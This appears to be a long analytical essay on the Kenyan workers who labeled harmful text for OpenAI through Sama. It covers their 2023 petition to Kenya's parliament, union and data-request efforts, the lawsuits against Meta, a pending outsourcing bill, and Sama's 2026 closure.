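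Okinyi's argument depends less on Sama's motive than on who had power over the work. If Sama's account is right, OpenAI could change what Sama's staff handled by sending new instructions, which is more control than a customer has when buying a finished service. Sama could refuse those instructions, and did, but the workers could neither change nor refuse them. They asked to carry on, and most of them lost their bonus while others lost their jobs. Perrigo mentions no compensation from either company. Sama bears more of the responsibility for these losses because it chose to cancel the text project along with the image work. OpenAI's share depends on who caused the misunderstanding.

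In 2026 a client, Meta, ended its contract with Sama. A Sama worker told Arends that Meta had emptied her team's work queues on the night a Swedish newspaper published an exposé of its smart glasses, and that Sama's staff understood the exposé to be why the contract later ended. Meta said that Sama was the employer, and Sama said that it had complied with Kenyan law. The episode is awkward for Okinyi as well as for the companies. His article recommends naming and shaming firms that mistreat data workers, but bad publicity may end a contract before it improves anyone's conditions.

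### Better terms or no work?

Sama says that it paid a fair wage for the region, and the randomized trial of its applicants suggests that its jobs were better than most of the alternatives. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that getting work in a developing country during the pandemic was "a blessing in itself". This raises the question of what OpenAI did wrong if the job left people better off than they would have been without it.

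The trial does not settle this for people who read abusive text all day. Even if they were better off too, the deal could still be unfair, for example if they suffered an avoidable injury because they had no better offer. Naftali Wambalo, another former Sama worker, told CBS News that companies should not treat $2 as enough for a Kenyan when they would pay $30 for the same job in the United States. His argument goes too far on wages, because living costs differ and equal pay would remove much of the reason to hire in Nairobi. It is more convincing on safety, because a Kenyan who reads abusive text all day needs a competent counsellor as much as an American does.

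OpenAI could not run Sama's payroll, and it probably had little influence over Sama as a whole because its contracts were far smaller than Facebook's. But it could have written a minimum wage for the project and a daily limit on exposure to harmful content into the contracts that set the price. Fairwork now certifies client companies that include its standards in their supplier agreements, and carries out follow-up audits one to two years later. Margarida Silva, a researcher at the Dutch non-profit SOMO, told Arends that the big technology companies could use their power to secure good conditions, because they create the need for the work and the conditions under which it happens.

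Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that he wanted people in these jobs to have "better working conditions", better pay and respect for their rights. He was not asking for the project to stop. The workers who wanted it to continue do not count against his case, because someone who wants to keep a job can also want it to be safer.

Better terms could mean fewer jobs in Kenya. Okinyi and his co-authors concede that firms may move to places with more favourable laws. CBS News reports that Remotasks, a piecework platform run by the American company Scale AI, shut down in Kenya in March 2024 as workers began to complain publicly.

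Fairwork sees this competition as part of the underlying problem. It argues that without binding rules or global standards, the market rewards speed, scale and low costs, while workers carry the risk. SOMO counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labeling, so a client that finds one supplier too expensive can try many others, and a supplier that raises wages on its own may lose the contract. There is good reason to press the client, which can agree to pay more, although it may then lose ground to competitors that do not. Okinyi and his co-authors therefore want rules that cover whole regions of Africa or the entire continent, so that firms have fewer places to move to.

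## What the workers demanded and what came of it

The demands Okinyi described to The Wall Street Journal are fairly general: better pay, better conditions and respect for workers' rights. TCA, the organisation he co-founded, also campaigns for mental-health support and tries to keep workers out of precarious short contracts. In The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, Kings Korodi, another TCA co-founder, said that after labeling text for ChatGPT he kept dreaming about what he had read, fell into depression, and bought whatever antidepressants he could afford.

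Workers have also demanded to know what a job involves and which company it serves. The 2023 petitioners complained that their contracts had not properly described the work. The African Content Moderators Union has tried to identify the client companies that its members' employers work for.

### The petition

Okinyi, Richard Mathenge, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya petitioned Kenya's National Assembly in July 2023. According to Musau, they asked the Assembly's Public Petitions Committee to investigate Sama and other firms in Kenya that do content moderation and AI work for companies such as Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also wanted MPs to examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected young workers, and thought companies that contribute to exploitation should lose their licences.

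The workers wanted Parliament to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, amend the Employment Act to protect outsourced workers, and amend occupational health law so that exposure to harmful content counts as a hazard. The last change might have helped most in practice, because employers would find it harder to treat reading about abuse all day as ordinary office work.

Press reports described the petition as a call to investigate OpenAI, but the requests they quote mainly concern the outsourcing firms and the ministry. Nairobi News noted that the petitioners had not sued Sama or OpenAI. Starting with Sama made sense because Kenyan MPs can summon a manager in Nairobi more easily than one in San Francisco, but it meant that the workers' main formal complaint did not directly test Okinyi's claim about the client company.

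There is no known committee hearing, report or finding on the petition. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) gives the status, as of August 20, 2026, of 118 petitions presented since November 2022, and this one is not among them. The tracker covers only petitions presented to the House, so the omission does not prove that MPs rejected it. The tracker also skips more than two dozen petition numbers from 2023, so some petitions may have received a number and gone no further. Okinyi's could be one of them, but this is a guess.

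Parliament was able to deal with other petitions about technology, including one from digital workers. An MP presented a petition to ban TikTok in August 2023, and the House adopted a committee report on it in February 2026. A petition from an association of app-based motorcycle riders, which wanted legal recognition and protection, took less than seven months from presentation to adoption in April 2025.

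Adar (2024), in *ICT committee wants digital reforms, in talks over BPO market opportunity*, reports that the chair of the National Assembly's communication committee visited Sama's delivery centre. The committee promised to help with legal reforms that would win Kenya a larger share of the global outsourcing market. This was not the kind of interest the petitioners wanted from MPs, and the visit was not a reply to them, since they had petitioned a different committee.

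### The union and the data requests

A union can campaign without registration, but registration gives it legal powers. Under Kenya's Labour Relations Act, a registered union can sue in its own name, and an employer must recognise it for collective bargaining once it represents a simple majority of the staff eligible to join. The African Content Moderators Union was still seeking registration in September 2024, and it is unclear whether the authorities have granted it since.

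Even with registration, the union could not easily bargain with OpenAI. The workers' formal employer is the outsourcing firm, so the union would negotiate with Sama or a similar firm over money that the client had already agreed to pay. The union would also find it hard to reach a majority at any one firm, because its 400 or so members worked at several companies in 2024 and some, like Okinyi, had left the firm they were complaining about.

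In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook content at Sama, tried to form a union, and Sama fired him. The company says he had bullied and coerced colleagues. But Vota notes that, according to TIME, his dismissal letter also said he had put Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk. This suggests that Sama's managers were thinking about their client when they handled the labor dispute, whatever they thought of Motaung's behaviour.

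The union has achieved more on transparency. Five members joined a study with Personaldata.io, a Swiss non-profit, and asked companies for any personal data held about them. Data protection laws often give people the right to this data. If an outsourcing firm has passed a worker's records to a client, a full answer should reveal that, even when non-disclosure agreements keep the client's name secret.

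The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025) carries the news site Rest of World's account of the study, which describes two of the requests. Kauna Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator based in Nigeria, wrote to both Sama and Meta. Personaldata.io's director said Malgwi could rely on European law because Sama had an office in the Netherlands. Sama sent her some payslips and part of her non-disclosure agreement, but she said it did not tell her it had shared her data with Meta, which she learned from Meta's reply.

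Mathenge wrote to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing firm where he had worked in customer service. After a month it sent him very little, and some of that was inaccessible. Teleperformance said it had contacted the people who made requests within 14 days and advised them on how Kenya's data protection law applied. Sama and Meta did not comment before the article came out.

Malgwi's experience shows that data requests can work, because one company's reply revealed what the other had left out. But the link it confirmed was already public, and neither request concerned OpenAI. The study also produced maps that trace work from 39 African countries through outsourcing firms to clients including Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Five requests could hardly have provided all of this, so the maps probably draw on other information too. Data requests also come too late for the workers' main purpose, since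 people need to know the client and the content before they accept a job.

### The cases against Meta

The closest legal test of Okinyi's argument comes from former Facebook moderators who are suing Meta and Sama in Nairobi. OpenAI is not a defendant, but the cases are relevant to it because they test whether an outsourcing firm's workers can sue the client company in Kenya, and what would make that company liable.

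Motaung filed the first case in May 2022. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* sets out the arguments. Meta's lawyers say that Meta "was not and has never been his employer". Motaung's lawyers answer that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems and worked closely with Facebook's employees, and Meta's software tracked their screen time. Motaung wants compensation, and wants outsourced moderators to have the same health care and pay scale as Meta's employees.

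A larger group sued in March 2023 over losing their jobs. They allege that Sama and Meta dismissed them for speaking up, and that Meta told Majorel, the firm that took over the moderation contract, not to hire them. Meta argued in both cases that Kenyan courts had no power over a company based elsewhere. It lost, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed its appeals. This is the most useful result so far for someone in Okinyi's position, because OpenAI would probably struggle to make the same objection.

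In June 2023 a judge also called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) reports. According to DW's *Kenya*, the court noted that the moderators used Meta's technology and had to meet its performance and accuracy metrics. The court ordered Meta to provide them with medical, psychiatric and psychological care.

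The ruling was interim, though the headline from Foxglove, which supports the moderators, makes it sound more final. The employment court later found that Meta was not in contempt. According to The Standard, the Court of Appeal has also lifted the orders that made Sama keep employing the moderators, because the lower court had set no end date.

The court has since combined the cases, brought by 187 former moderators, but has still made no finding on liability. In April 2026 it refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim and ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination. The director's disputed statements include the claim that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

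A final judgment against Meta would help Okinyi's argument but would not settle it. Meta's moderators used its systems for years, while the OpenAI project lasted about five months, and OpenAI says it set no productivity targets. But OpenAI selected the passages, and its researchers took questions about labels. A court might see this involvement as control over the work, or as what any customer does when ordering a specialised service.

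Time may be a bigger obstacle. Kenya's Employment Act normally gives workers three years to sue over a job, and Sama delivered its last labels to OpenAI in March 2022. The moderators brought their cases as constitutional petitions, which have no fixed deadline. Okinyi's team might still be able to do the same, although a court could hold the delay against them.

### The bill before parliament

In its June 2023 ruling, the court also told the government to review the law on digital work, according to a trainee solicitor's summary of the judgment (Mc Laughlin, 2023). The most important proposal since then, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, could change the law in a way the petitioners did not want.

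People disagree about what the bill would do. According to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, it would stop employers from escaping responsibility on the grounds that someone else benefits directly from the work. Okinyi and his co-authors see this as good for workers, but digital workers who oppose the bill say it would shield technology companies from lawsuits. Both could be right. Making the outsourcing firm liable for every claim would help a worker who sues Sama, but it would hurt one who sues Meta or OpenAI if it also meant that nobody else was liable.

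President William Ruto's comments support the second reading. Nation quotes him telling an audience that Sama's people had faced "real trouble" in court and that the law had changed, "so nobody will take you to court again on any matter". The law had not changed, because the bill still needed the National Assembly's approval. Aaron Cheruiyot, the senator behind the bill, gives a milder account in The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*. He says that Kenya needs such measures to compete for investment and that its labor laws would still apply to employment disputes.

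A group of digital workers asked the High Court to stop the bill, arguing that the Senate had passed it without proper public consultation. In June 2026 the judge dismissed their case as premature because a bill is not yet law. Kipruto (2026) reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that the bill was still at its second reading on July 8, with debate due to resume on July 28. Frida Mwangi, who chairs a union of gig workers, told the radio station Spice FM that the bill has merits but overlooks people who work through outsourcing firms. There is no sign that parliament has passed any of the three changes Okinyi and the other petitioners sought.

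### Sama closes

Sama left content moderation in early 2023. Vota puts the job losses at about 200, while Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions* says the firm laid off 260 moderators. Sama kept labeling data for Meta, which seemed a safer business, until Meta ended that contract too.

On April 16, 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. It told Capital FM that it had tried and failed to keep the work. In TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, the company promised counselling and help with the transition, and said it would continue data annotation and model evaluation. Less than seven months later, Perrigo reported that creditors had received a letter saying Sama was winding down and selling its assets. The firm blamed lawsuits for the closure.

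The lawsuits probably contributed to Sama's failure, since they cost money and may scare off clients. One group of 185 moderators sought $1.6 billion, far more than a firm like Sama could plausibly pay. But Sama had also just lost Meta, a client that Vota says had shaped it for nine years, and a company explaining its failure to creditors has some reason to blame outsiders. Without Sama's accounts, it is hard to tell whether it could have survived the lawsuits if Meta had stayed.

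The liquidation leaves workers with fewer companies to pursue. People suing a company in liquidation generally have to wait with its other creditors for a share of whatever its assets sell for. The Facebook moderators can still pursue Meta. Okinyi's team has no known case against OpenAI, and if Sama ceases to exist, OpenAI will be the only party left to the contract they worked under.

The evidence may also be at risk. Sama probably holds the payslips, employment contracts, counselling records and productivity targets that could settle many of the disputes about the OpenAI project. Somebody would need to ask the liquidators to preserve them.

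The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa, wants compensation for data workers, investigations into the companies involved and stricter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). It complains that workers end up pursuing a contractor because they cannot hold the company that benefits accountable. Sama's closure strengthens that complaint.

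A less flattering reading of these events is that the campaign led to Kenyans losing their jobs. Ruto said Sama had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble", and Sama itself blames lawsuits. These were good jobs by local standards. According to research cited by Vota, Sama's delivery centre paid about $301 a month with benefits, roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. In the trial of Sama's applicants, women who got training and a job referral earned 60% more than the comparison group. A worker who lost such a job in April could reasonably doubt that the lawsuits had helped them.

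This reading deserves to be taken seriously, and the petitioners' own wish to have licences withdrawn would have put jobs at risk. But it does not explain the largest job losses very well. Those 1,108 people lost their jobs when Meta left, after reports that Sama's workers had to view private footage from Meta's smart glasses. HapaKenya (2026) suspects that legal and regulatory pressure also played a part, but bases this mainly on the timing. Some of the work also stayed in Nairobi, where Majorel took over Facebook's moderation from Sama.

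The moderators say Sama and Meta dismissed them for complaining, and the court has not yet decided whether they are right. If they are, better protection against retaliation would be a more sensible response than workers keeping quiet.

### Have conditions improved?

Recent reporting suggests that many Kenyan labelers still face the problems Okinyi described. 404 Media reports that labelers often earn only a few dollars a day. It interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company and developed insomnia and PTSD. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, mental health services and benefits, and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. These demands are close to those Okinyi and his colleagues made in 2023.

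Asia is an organizer describing his own experience, so his account does not show what is typical. There has also been some improvement in pay at Sama, but the company is now closing. Its lowest salary in Kenya, reported by Fairwork for August 2025, was almost 50% higher than the basic pay of agents on the OpenAI project, though inflation has offset part of the difference.

The rules on disclosure and refusal in OpenAI's October 2026 supplier code come closer to meeting the workers' demands. However, it is hard to check whether any labeler in Nairobi has benefited, because OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms.
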